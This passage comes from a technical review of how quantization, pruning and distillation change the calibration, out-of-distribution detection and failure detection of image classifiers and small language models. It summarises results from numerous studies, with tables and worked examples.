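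Xia and colleagues suggest that better calibration could make a network's accuracy less robust to quantization. They compared a very overconfident ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 with a better calibrated ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As answers given with higher confidence began to change, each changed answer added more errors in the ResNet-50 than in the ResNet-56. However, they acknowledge that the same number of bits can produce different amounts of noise in different networks, so the comparison supports their argument but doesn't prove it.

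Temperature scaling avoids the conflict because it does not change the trained network. A temperature of 2 halves both the gaps between the logits and the rounding errors in them, so rounding changes exactly the same answers. Deep ensembles also improve calibration without changing how each network is trained. Label smoothing and training losses that penalise miscalibration change the network, so they might reduce the protection. Xia and colleagues left this question to later work.

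### Small transformers at 8, 6 and 4 bits

In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) tested small vision transformers with the same design but different training. Some were trained only on ImageNet-1K, while others were first trained on ImageNet-22K, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes. They quantized all the models with RepQ-ViT, a post-training method, and averaged each result over three random seeds. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-1K, followed by NLL, with weights and activations at the same precision.

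| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3, ImageNet-22K first | 82.7%, 0.733 | 82.6%, 0.819 | 81.4%, 1.002 | 65.3%, 1.662 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet-1K only | 81.3%, 0.894 | 81.2%, 0.897 | 80.1%, 0.974 | 66.9%, 1.927 |
| ViT, ImageNet-22K first | 81.3%, 0.673 | 81.2%, 0.682 | 80.3%, 0.726 | 64.8%, 1.486 |
| DeiT, ImageNet-1K only | 79.8%, 0.883 | 79.7%, 0.888 | 78.8%, 0.945 | 67.9%, 1.512 |

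The first row shows that an accuracy test can miss a change in confidence. At 8 bits, the network in that row lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, but its NLL rose from 0.733 to 0.819. In other words, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right class fell from 48% to 44%. The other three networks hardly changed at 8 bits. Kuang and Wong did not report ECE, so it is unclear whether the first network became overconfident or underconfident, or whether a new temperature would have corrected the problem.

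A more accurate version of a network can have a worse NLL. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the same DeiT3 had an accuracy of 73.5% and an NLL of 1.171. With 8-bit weights and 4-bit activations, its accuracy was higher, at 76.3%, but its NLL was worse, at 1.325.

For the detection test, Kuang and Wong compared ViT and DeiT3 networks, each with and without the larger pretraining. They used softmax confidence as the detector and measured AUPR-out, which is about 17.5% for random guessing. The table shows the average loss over five collections of unfamiliar images.

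| Network | Points of AUPR-out lost from 32 to 4 bits |
|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-22K first | 15.0 |
| ViT, ImageNet-1K only | 9.5 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet-22K first | 19.2 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet-1K only | 12.0 |

In both pairs, the network with the larger pretraining lost more. At 4 bits, the pretrained ViT was still ahead of its counterpart, though its lead had shrunk from 7.6 points to 2.1. The pretrained DeiT3 started 3.3 points behind its counterpart, and the gap grew to 10.5. A sixth collection, ImageNet-O, gave a similar pattern, but the pretrained networks had already seen its images, which come from ImageNet-22K.

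Kuang and Wong suggest that large-scale pretraining may make detection more fragile at low precision, and that data augmentation may help. The ViT pair is the better evidence because its two networks differ only in data and total training time. The DeiT3 networks also differ in augmentation, label smoothing and number of epochs.

The results do not settle whether label smoothing makes accuracy more fragile. In the first table, the three networks trained with it lost 11.9, 16.5 and 17.4 points of accuracy at 4 bits, and the one trained without it lost 14.4.

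Attention maps, which show where a network directs its attention, were a poor guide to how well it detected unfamiliar inputs. At 4 bits, the maps looked stable for the pretrained DeiT3, whose detection fell most. In the DeiT3 trained only on ImageNet-1K, bright spots moved around the image, but detection fell less.

Every 4-bit network in the first table lost at least 11.9 points of accuracy on familiar images, so an engineer would have caught the problem with an ordinary accuracy test. A network that passes that test and fails later is more worrying.

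### Losses that appear only under changed conditions

Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, describe networks of this kind. They stored the weights at 4 bits and did not quantize the activations. A small transformer, DeiT-S, lost only 0.9 points of accuracy on clean ImageNet images, from 79.9% to 78.9%. On strongly altered images it lost more:

| Test images | 32 bits | 4-bit weights | With the repair |
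|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 39.5% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 33.2% | 28.9% | 29.3% |
| ImageNet, impulse noise | 32.8% | 28.9% | 29.2% |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 68.6% | 64.6% | 65.7% |

The researchers chose the worst cases to illustrate the problem, so the average loss would be smaller. The tests also measured accuracy under covariate shift but not whether the network's confidence fell along with its accuracy, so they don't show how many of the new mistakes a device could withhold.

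Their repair, Recti-Q, leaves the quantized network as it is and adds a small correction to its last layer:

z = (W + (α/r) BA) u,

where u is the list of features, W is the quantized last layer, and z is the list of corrected logits. The matrix A reduces the features to r numbers, B turns these into one adjustment per class, and α sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so the network's answers are unchanged when training begins. Only A and B then learn, using 5% of the clean ImageNet training images and no altered ones.

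With r = 64, the correction adds 0.34 MB to a 26 MB network that took 84 MB before quantization. For the sketches, a version with r = 4 took 6 KB and recovered 0.8 points. A company could send a file this small to devices already in use. A correction given only the logits recovered nothing, which suggests that the features still held information that the quantized last layer did not use well.

The correction made almost no difference at 2 bits, where rounding was so severe that the network's accuracy on clean images fell to 4.6%. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues did not test images of new classes, so Recti-Q is not a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

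It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from repairing quantization. On images with impulse noise, a ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 points from quantization but gained 7.4 from the correction. The method had hardly compressed that network, from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, so the extra training of the last layer evidently helped for some other reason. Adding the same correction to the 32-bit networks would show how much of the benefit comes from offsetting low precision.

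### When lower precision helps

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of quantized image models, found both improvements and losses. It applied 16 quantization methods to 10 vision-language models, including several versions of CLIP, in more than 700,000 evaluation runs. In one set of 20,160 runs at 8 bits, nearly 40% had a lower ECE than the original model, and 8.5% improved in both calibration and accuracy.

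The effect of quantization depended heavily on the training data. Models trained on carefully selected images and captions often became better calibrated. In models trained on LAION, a much noisier collection from the web, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 49% on average. Post-training quantization of the text encoder was especially harmful, raising ECE by 98% on average. Quantizing both the image and text encoders distorts both sides of the comparison between image and label. Brief quantization-aware training left average ECE 5% below its original level.

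The researchers also refitted the scale of the logits after quantization, a form of temperature scaling. This lowered the average ECE to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the original models, which were not refitted. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a new temperature would have improved many of the original models too. The comparison therefore shows that miscalibration after quantization is easy to repair, but not that quantized models are better calibrated.

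The gains in detection also depend on which runs are counted. Averaged over all 8-bit runs, the AUROC of ConvNeXt, a convolutional model, changed by between −2.6% and +0.1%, depending on the method. Among runs that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on familiar images, it rose by 2.5% to 18.3%, far more than any other model gained. This filter kept about half of the 8-bit runs but only 12% of those with 4-bit weights. The filter is reasonable, because an engineer would also reject a quantized model that had lost much of its accuracy, but it makes quantization look safer than it is for someone who skips that check.

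Bouguerra and colleagues attribute the improvements to the uneven effect of rounding noise. A network's features vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, but rounding adds a similar amount of noise to all of them. If the noise has a variance of 1, a direction with a variance of 100 still carries a clear signal, while one with a variance of 1 becomes half noise. Quantization therefore mostly removes fine detail. They think ConvNeXt had relied on fine textures that also occur in unfamiliar images, so losing them made its confidence on those images less misleading.

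Reducing numerical precision sometimes makes models less robust, though. In tests on images of animals in typical and unexpected settings, simple post-training quantization widened the relative accuracy gap between the two settings by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. The lower-precision models seem to have relied more on the background.

One remedy is to rotate the activations before rounding them. For example, a suitable rotation turns the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 into 4, 4, 4 and 4, which have the same overall length but half the maximum, so they can be rounded in finer steps. The network can undo the rotation afterwards. Accuracy fell by more than 5% in 62% of runs with simple post-training quantization, but in only 5.6% with rotation. Combining rotation with learned step sizes eliminated drops this large and prevented any significant increase in reliance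 on backgrounds at 8 bits.

### Pruning with and without a new task

Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, pruned trained CIFAR-10 networks by up to 70% and trained them for another 40 epochs. When they removed single weights, ECE was lower than in the original network at every pruning level. When they removed whole filters, ECE stayed at or below the original up to 50% pruning. For whole channels, the limit was 40% in one network and 50% in the other. Beyond these limits, ECE did not rise much.

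Pruning did not worsen calibration on corrupted images either, and it did not reduce accuracy on them, except in a ResNet-164 that had lost about 60% or more of its channels. But pruning did not solve the general problem of changed conditions. At the strongest level of corruption, ECE rose by more than 400% with or without pruning.

The original networks were trained for 160 epochs, and the pruned ones for another 40 at a low learning rate. Some of the improvement in ECE could come from those additional epochs. An unpruned network with the same extra training would have been a better comparison.

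Misra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression*, reached the opposite conclusion when they gave pruned networks a new task. They used visual prompting, which leaves a network's weights unchanged and learns a pattern to add around every input image. A rule then matches the network's old classes to the new ones. An engineer can thus reuse one compressed network for several tasks and store only a small pattern for each.

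On all eight new tasks, the unpruned ResNet-50 had a lower ECE than versions pruned by any of three methods, and calibration generally got worse as more weights were removed. Some of the pruned networks had matched the original's accuracy on ImageNet, so that accuracy was not enough to predict the worse calibration. Pruning also reduced accuracy on the new tasks. A pruned ResNet-18 that was as accurate as the original on ImageNet was more than 50 percentage points less accurate at classifying pet breeds.

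As Misra and colleagues reduced the precision of transformers from 32 bits to 2, ECE on the new tasks stayed the same or fell. Accuracy often fell too, but the quantized networks became less confident in both right and wrong answers, whereas the pruned networks often stayed just as confident when they were wrong.

A network can therefore become much less accurate and still have a low ECE. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% while average confidence falls from 95% to 72%, the gap narrows from 5 points to 2, but the network makes three times as many mistakes. The device would have to withhold many more answers to stay equally reliable.

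There is less evidence on how pruning affects the detection of unfamiliar images. In *Multiobjective Evolutionary Pruning of Deep Neural Networks with Transfer Learning*, Poyatos, Molina and colleagues (2023) assumed that heavy pruning could harm a detector that relies on a network's activations. They used an evolutionary algorithm to prune the last layers while balancing accuracy, size and detection. Combining several differently pruned versions improved accuracy and detection. Since these versions can share their earlier layers, the ensemble should need less memory than one made of separate networks.

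### Does a student inherit its teacher's caution?

Distillation could in principle give a small network some of a large network's ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), student image classifiers had AUROCs close to their teachers', even when the two had different designs. Using outlier exposure to improve a teacher's detection also improved its student's detection on the same kinds of images.

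Similar scores alone do not prove that the student learned from the teacher to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, because a network trained without a teacher might have done as well. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares ordinary and distilled versions of five image networks. Softmax confidence was a better detector in the distilled versions, but other detectors gave mixed results. Nearest-neighbour detection improved by 27% in ResNet-50 and worsened by 9% in DeiT-B.

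The most carefully controlled experiment used internet traffic instead of images. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, trained networks to recognise 102 web services from encrypted traffic and held back other services to use as unfamiliar inputs. One teacher was a group of five networks with 11.3 million parameters in total, and the other was a single wide network with almost the same accuracy. Abbasi used each teacher to train a student with 101,000 parameters, and fixed the predictions and methods before looking at any test results.

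With energy or softmax confidence as the detector, the distilled students detected unfamiliar traffic no better than a student trained directly on the labels and then temperature-scaled. When Abbasi later tried a feature-based detector, the teacher's AUROC was 7.3 points higher than the directly trained student's, and one version of distillation gave its student most of that gain. But a student trained with label smoothing and no teacher gained even more. Abbasi added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation. Several earlier studies found instead that label smoothing harms detection.

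The temperature during distillation affects how much a student can learn about its teacher. At temperature 1, a confident teacher's probabilities look almost like ordinary labels. At temperature 4, the pet app's probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 become 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20, which gives the student much more information about the less likely classes. In Abbasi's tuning, temperature 1 produced the most accurate students, but a student's suspicion scores resembled its own teacher's only at temperature 4.

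Students can also inherit their teachers' faults. A teacher that relied on a misleading feature passed its overconfidence to a student that was trained on data without that feature. This is a reason to check the teacher's calibration before distilling it.

Abbasi's results and the image results may not contradict each other. Outlier exposure had trained the image teachers to make low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and that low confidence appears directly in the probabilities that a student copies. Abbasi's teachers had no such training, and most of their advantage was in their features.

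### Why the results conflict

A label such as "4 bits" can refer to very different procedures. Kuang and Wong's DeiT-S lost 5.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. In the Recti-Q experiments, a DeiT-S with 4-bit weights lost 0.9 points. The 8-bit activations probably explain little of the difference, since quantizing both weights and activations to 8 bits lowered the accuracy of Kuang and Wong's network by less than 0.1 points. How the weights are rounded seems to matter more.

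Pruning percentages are just as hard to compare. At 50% pruning, Mitra and colleagues removed half the filters from certain layers in the first third of ResNet-110 and left the other layers intact. Misra and colleagues tested ResNet-50s with 80% to 98% of their weights removed. They also applied these networks to a new task without changing the remaining weights, whereas Mitra and colleagues trained their pruned networks further on the original task.

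Retraining may explain much of the disagreement about quantization too. Kuang and Wong did not retrain their networks after rounding them. The quantized transformers in the visual prompting study had been trained to work at low precision using a teacher network, and the 4-bit versions were more accurate on ImageNet than the originals. Calibration is more likely to survive compression when the network is retrained.

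Pretraining on more data seems to help in some cases and hurt in others. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on a model's spare capacity. Models that coped well when the researchers randomly switched off some weights also tended to cope well with post-training quantization. A smaller model trained on filtered data coped better than a larger one trained on noisy data, perhaps because it had not used up its capacity fitting caption errors. This might also explain Kuang and Wong's results, if learning 22,000 classes left their small transformers with less spare capacity, but nobody has tested that.

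Some studies disagree because they use different measures. Kuang and Wong measured the drop in AUPR-out only for softmax confidence. A detector that uses features could have lost more or less, as detectors did when Lee and Kang changed only the training recipe. When accuracy falls, NLL gets worse but ECE can improve, so two studies of the same 4-bit network could correctly report opposite effects on "calibration".

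### Comparing a network before and after compression

An engineer should run the original and compressed models on the same images and count the changed answers. Suppose 160 of 10,000 answers go from right to wrong and 140 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.17 points, so the loss could be due to chance. But the device now gives different answers for at least 300 images, and the engineer can check whether these mostly belong to one class or were taken in bad lighting.

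If the compressed network gets a new temperature, the original should also get one, fitted to the same images. If the compressed network trains for another 40 epochs, a copy of the original should too. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of compression with the effects of recalibration or extra training. Calibration results should include ECE before and after fitting the new temperature, along with accuracy and NLL.

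Detection is worth testing at the old threshold as well as a new one. Suppose a device accepts any image with a confidence above 0.6, which lets through 95% of familiar images. If compression lowers all the confidences, the same threshold might accept only 85% of familiar images, and false alarms would triple from 5% to 15%. AUROC and FPR95 could stay the same, since neither uses the old threshold. Testing more than one type of detector on both near-OOD and far-OOD images would show whether any loss is general.

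Both versions also need testing on blurred and darkened images, as recommended earlier, because some losses from compression appear only on those images. If the quantization method involves random choices or sample data, the engineer should repeat the quantization several times and report the failures as well as the successes.

The final test has to use the program that will run on the device. Many researchers, including Bouguerra and colleagues, only simulate quantization on a graphics card, and real conversion tools can give different results. When Hu and colleagues converted the same wildlife classifier to 8 bits with two tools, its accuracy on familiar images fell by 8.3 points with CoreML and by 19.0 points with TensorFlow Lite.

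## Compression experiments on language models

A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, so its top probability is an obvious measure of confidence. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers have to decide how to turn those steps into a single confidence score. When quantized to 4 bits, some small language models became less accurate but stayed just as confident, while others hardly changed. The outcome depends on the model, the quantization method and the measure of confidence.

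### Four ways to measure confidence

The simplest measure of confidence works only for multiple-choice questions. The prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher applies softmax to the logits of the letters A to D alone. This takes one pass through the model, but it ignores every other token the model might have written. Khan, L and Misri (2026) found in *Bits or permutations?* that in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the four letters held 79% of the probability for the next token at 16 bits, but only 57% at 4 bits. If the letters have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.07, the measured confidence is 0.30 / 0.57, or 0.53.

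A researcher can estimate a model's confidence in a free-text answer by combining the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their average is 0.73. The product makes long answers look doubtful because every extra token lowers it. The average avoids this, but it can hide a single doubtful token, such as the last digit of a year. Both also depend on wording, because the probability of one answer is split between phrasings such as "Paris" and "It is Paris".

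Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If 8 of 10 answers match, the confidence is 0.8. This also works for longer answers if a program can tell when two texts mean the same thing. However, it takes a lot of computation for a small device. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, note that sampling chains of reasoning takes hundreds of tokens per question, whereas reading the letter probabilities takes a single pass.

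A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which requires no access to its probabilities. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested this on a model that answers questions about photographs. The stated confidence was better calibrated than the average token probability, with an ECE of 1.1% compared with 5.3%, but it was much worse for deciding which answers to withhold. Its failure AUROC was 56%, barely better than guessing, compared with 95% for the average token probability.

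### What counts as an unfamiliar question

A horse is unfamiliar to an app trained only on dogs, cats and rabbits. It is much harder to say what is unfamiliar to a language model whose training data covers most of the web. Few people outside the developer can search that data, and a model that writes text has no fixed list of classes that an input could fall outside. A question about an obscure village can use ordinary words and grammar even if the model never learned the answer.

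Researchers therefore test related problems. Some ask the model questions that the accompanying text does not answer, and others blur or darken the photographs they give it. Most measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is failure detection rather than OOD detection.

Knowing more facts does not by itself stop a model from guessing. Of the models listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, answering 67% of the questions correctly. But the far smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of guessing on questions it could not answer, at 1%.

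### Mixed results from quantization

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) compressed language models with GPTQ, a post-training method that uses sample text to limit rounding errors. At 4 bits, the models gave less probability to the right answers. The effect varied with model family and size, and was greatest on questions where the original model was already unsure. As with image classifiers, rounding matters most when the top two options are close.

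A model can assign less probability to the right answer without becoming much less confident. Suppose the probability of the right option falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If the three wrong options get 0.2 each, the model is still right but less confident. If one wrong option gets 0.55, the model is wrong and almost as confident as before.

A year later, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found mostly small effects in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. They tested Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 at 8 and 4 bits, on tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions and recognising toxic comments. Accuracy usually fell by 1% to 4%. Average confidence was also fairly stable, with some exceptions at 4 bits. Llama-2-7B's confidence fell by 13% on toxic comments and 11% on questions about everyday physics, and Mistral-7B's fell by 10% on choosing how a text continues.

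Singh and Sajjad measured calibration with a version of ECE that puts the same number of answers in each bin and treats each class separately. At 8 bits, Llama-2-7B was consistently better calibrated than the unquantized model, while Phi-2's calibration error changed erratically. At 4 bits, Phi-2's calibration was stable or better, and Llama-2-7B's results were mixed. Calibration stayed the same or got worse for the Qwen models and tended to improve for Mistral-7B. They concluded that the changes were too small to make quantized models unreliable.

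A broader test suggests that quantization worsens calibration more often than it improves it. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Depending on the 4-bit method, ECE was worse than the original model's in 58% to 67% of the 72 model-benchmark pairs, and accuracy was worse in 76% to 85%. These percentages do not measure the size of the changes, so they are compatible with the small effects Singh and Sajjad found.

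### Confidence across subjects

An average over all questions can hide differences between subject areas. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct at about 5-bit and at 16-bit precision on the same 3,000 trivia questions, and measured confidence by the average log probability of the tokens.

| Subject | Failure AUROC, 5 bits | Failure AUROC, 16 bits | M-ratio, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits |
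|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 71.0% | 68.0% | 0.61 | 1.54 |
| History | 66.9% | 67.2% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Geography | 62.9% | 66.8% | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| Science | 61.9% | 64.3% | 1.35 | 1.44 |

The subjects ranked in the same order at both precisions by failure AUROC, but by M-ratio, arts moved from last place at 5 bits to first at 16 bits. The M-ratio divides a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by a measure of how well the model performs the task. It is meant to make easy and hard subjects comparable, but it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For arts, the ratio was 0.540 / 0.891 at 5 bits and 0.862 / 0.559 at 16 bits.

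This instability undermined an experiment in which Cacioli trained the model to separate right and wrong science answers more clearly. Cacioli chose science because it had the lowest M-ratio in an earlier test at 5 bits, but the trained versions could only run at 16 bits, where science already had a high ratio. The training doubled the gap in average confidence between right and wrong science answers but did not improve the underlying measure of how well confidence separated them.

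Precision may not be the whole explanation, because at 5 bits science had the lowest ratio in the earlier test (0.79) and the highest on the new questions (1.35). The failure AUROC looks like a safer guide, but history and geography were almost tied at 16 bits, and with one model and four subjects, the matching order could partly be luck.

### Removing attention layers

Attention layers let a language model combine information from different parts of a text, and they use much of its memory and computation. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 32 or 36 layers each. They ran a small sample of web text through each model, compared every attention layer's input with its output, and removed layers starting with those that changed their input least.

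Removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. For example, Llama-3 8B's accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 81.5% to 80.6% after eight layers were removed, but to 56.4% after 16 were removed.

Calibration generally suffered more. Counting each model on each of eight datasets separately, pruning worsened it in 31 of 40 cases:

| Model | Datasets with worse calibration |
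|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 of 8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 7 of 8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 5 of 8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 4 of 8 |

The Qwen-3 models became better calibrated when judging whether a text was positive or negative. Tropeano and colleagues think that pruning lowered both confidence and accuracy on this task, which narrowed the gap between them.

On the sentiment tasks, accuracy and calibration sometimes rose and fell sharply from one removed layer to the next. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that short labels cause this. If the answer is a single token, any disturbance affects the whole score, while errors in a longer answer can partly cancel out.

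The choice of prompt could also have affected the results, since the experiments used only one per dataset. The unpruned Llama-2 7B scored 62.3% on film reviews, and removing a single layer raised this to 78.0%. It seems unlikely that the layer did that much harm in general. The original model may have handled that prompt poorly, in which case some of the changes in calibration are weak evidence about the effects of pruning.

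### When confidence stays and accuracy falls

Khan and colleagues at Intel tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which are small enough for an ordinary laptop. They rounded the models' weights to the nearest step and asked each model 1,200 multiple-choice questions, repeating every question with the options in different orders. The last column of the table shows the ECE after averaging the probabilities over four option orders.

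| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | ECE, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16 bits | 49.4% | 67.6% | 18.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.6 billion | 4 bits | 35.1% | 68.3% | 33.2% | 8.7% |
| 0.6 billion | 3 bits | 25.4% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 16 bits | 67.4% | 91.4% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 4 bits | 61.8% | 90.2% | 28.4% | 8.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 3 bits | 26.6% | 61.7% | 35.1% | 6.0% |

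At 8 and 6 bits, ECE stayed within 2 percentage points of its original value. At 4 bits, both models were almost exactly as confident as the originals but right less often. Their confidence also became less useful for finding mistakes, with failure AUROC falling from 68.7% to 56.0% for the smaller model and from 77.7% to 75.0% for the larger one.

Much of the smaller model's misplaced confidence came from the position of the answer. At 4 bits, it chose option A 78% of the time, although the right answer appeared equally often in each position. When asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure, it chose A in all four orderings of the options, so it was right only when "flashlights and extra batteries" came first.

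Averaging fixes this because each option appears once in each position. If a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and every other letter 0.1, regardless of the options' content, each option averages (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.25, which is the correct confidence for a pure guess. If the content also has some influence, the right option keeps a small advantage. On the power-failure question, the flashlights option averaged 0.38 and the runner-up 0.24.

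Averaging over four orders raised the smaller model's 4-bit accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8% and the larger model's from 61.8% to 66.8%. The 3-bit models stayed close to chance accuracy. Their ECE was low after averaging only because their confidence had fallen close to their accuracy.

This takes four passes instead of one. Khan and colleagues compared setups by how much weight data the device has to read. Four passes at 4 bits require reading about as much data as one pass at 16 bits and were roughly as accurate. Two passes at 6 bits require about a quarter less and were more accurate than either, at 53.6% for the smaller model and 70.6% for the larger. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend using 6-bit weights, then as many orders as the device can handle, up to four.

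A device that can process all four orders together needs to read the weights only once, which makes averaging much more attractive. However, these models kept their vocabulary tables at 16 bits. If the device reads the full table in each pass, a 4-bit pass through the smaller model reads 46% as much data as a 16-bit pass, rather than 27%. More advanced quantization methods usually lose less accuracy at 3 and 4 bits, so averaging might recover less.

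### A second opinion from a quantized copy

If rounding mostly changes doubtful answers, a device might find its mistakes by comparing two copies of the same model. Khan and T tested this on 8,398 questions with the same two Qwen3 models. An 8-bit copy answered each question. The suspicion score was one minus the probability that a copy with fewer bits, given the same question, assigned to that answer.

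They compared this score with the entropy of the 8-bit copy's probabilities, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options and needs no second pass. They also tried asking the 8-bit copy again with the options shifted by one position.

| Score | Extra cost, in 8-bit passes | Failure AUROC, 0.6 billion | Failure AUROC, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 68.2% | 76.7% |
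| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 68.4% | 76.6% |
| Same copy, shifted options | 1.00 | 73.2% | 80.9% |

The second copy was therefore no better than the score that needed no extra computation. Its disagreement had a correlation of 0.83 with entropy, so it mostly repeated information the device already had. Shifting the options showed that some answers depended on the order of the options, which cannot be detected from a single reading.

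Coarser copies were worse at identifying wrong answers. The smaller model's 4-bit copy disagreed with the 8-bit copy on about half the questions, and this disagreement identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 55.0%. At 3 bits, disagreement was slightly worse than guessing. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as rounding them, so quantization had no particular advantage for this task.

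For calibration alone, Khan and T fitted a formula that takes much less computation. It turns three measures computed from the 8-bit copy's probabilities into a corrected confidence. ECE fell from 18.1% to 1.4% in the smaller model and from 21.2% to 2.1% in the larger. Like temperature scaling, this method needs labelled questions beforehand but no extra pass on the device. Khan and T fitted the formula on 4,199 questions and did not test smaller sets.

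A device that can call on a larger model may not need a second reading. Suppose the 0.6-billion-parameter model passes its most doubtful questions to the 1.7-billion-parameter one. If it chooses them using shifted options, which requires a second reading, and passes on 20%, the combined accuracy is 56.7%. If it chooses them by entropy instead, it can pass on 51% for the same total compute and reach 61.3%.

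### Keeping the original model's doubts

Yang and colleagues tried to choose sample text for GPTQ that would preserve the original model's uncertainty. They scored the doubt in each candidate question as

doubt = 1 − (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two options. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a doubt of 0.98, and 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. They then mixed the most doubtful questions with ordinary samples.

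The right mixture should depend on what the model is used for. Suppose borderline cases make up a share θ of the inputs that matter and a share r of the samples. Yang and colleagues prove that the average loss on those inputs differs from the average loss on the samples by at most |θ − r|, if borderline and other inputs don't overlap and each loss is between 0 and 1. This suggests choosing r close to θ, but an upper limit can't determine the best mixture exactly.

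One test used SQuAD2, a set of questions about short passages, some of them unanswerable. The model had to decide whether each question was answerable, much as a device has to decide whether to withhold an answer. The 4-bit models made the same decision as the originals 74.5% of the time when the samples came from Wikipedia text. Agreement rose to 85.0% when 75% of the samples were doubtful questions, but was 80.8% when all of them were.

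The same 75% mixture did worse on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where agreement was 81.8%. Choosing samples only by low confidence gave 83.6%, and NF4, a different 4-bit method, gave 86.4%. No method was best on both multiple-choice questions and SQuAD2, and even the best one on SQuAD2 changed about 15% of the decisions. A compressed model that closely matches the original also keeps any overconfidence the original had.

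It is therefore safer to quantize the model before choosing the threshold for withholding answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes thresholds designed to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. When the researchers set these thresholds using the quantized model, the error rate stayed within the limit at 8 and 4 bits for all three models they tested. The share of questions answered was less stable, because 4-bit quantization raised the uncertainty scores of one model, Gemma.

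### Questions about poor photographs

Ferdous tested whether a vision-language model can still recognise its mistakes when photographs are blurred, badly lit, tilted or heavily compressed. The test used 100 food pictures in 19 versions, with four possible answers for each picture. Confidence was the average token probability, except where noted in the table.

| Qwen2-VL model | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Failure AUROC, stated confidence | Replies that stated a confidence |
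|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 16 bits | 90.4% | 95% | 56% | 99% |
| 2 billion, 4 bits | 88.8% | 80% | 61% | 64% |
| 7 billion, 4 bits | 93.5% | 98% | 69% | 100% |

Quantizing the small model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but its AUROC by 15 points. It also made the model omit the required confidence from about a third of its replies, which named only the food. For those replies, a device that relied on stated confidence would have had nothing to compare with its threshold.

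For each 4-bit model, Ferdous then set a threshold at which it answered 90% of the questions about clean photographs, and kept that threshold for the other photographs. Under severe glare, the 2-billion-parameter model answered 65% of the questions and got 18% of those answers wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model answered only 44% but made no mistakes. The larger model withheld more answers as the pictures got worse.

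These differences are based on few errors, since a model with 90% accuracy gets only about 10 of 100 pictures wrong. Ferdous left out the conditions with too few errors to calculate an AUROC. The experiments also didn't include a 16-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model, so its good result doesn't show that larger models lose nothing at 4 bits.

### Comparing the findings

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Proskurina and colleagues found less probability on right answers, while Khan and colleagues found unchanged confidence in the chosen answers. Both happen when probability shifts from a right option to a wrong one. Singh and Sajjad found milder effects, which could be because they used mostly larger models or because their 4-bit method was more refined than simple rounding. Training may also matter, as Bouguerra and colleagues found for CLIP-type models.

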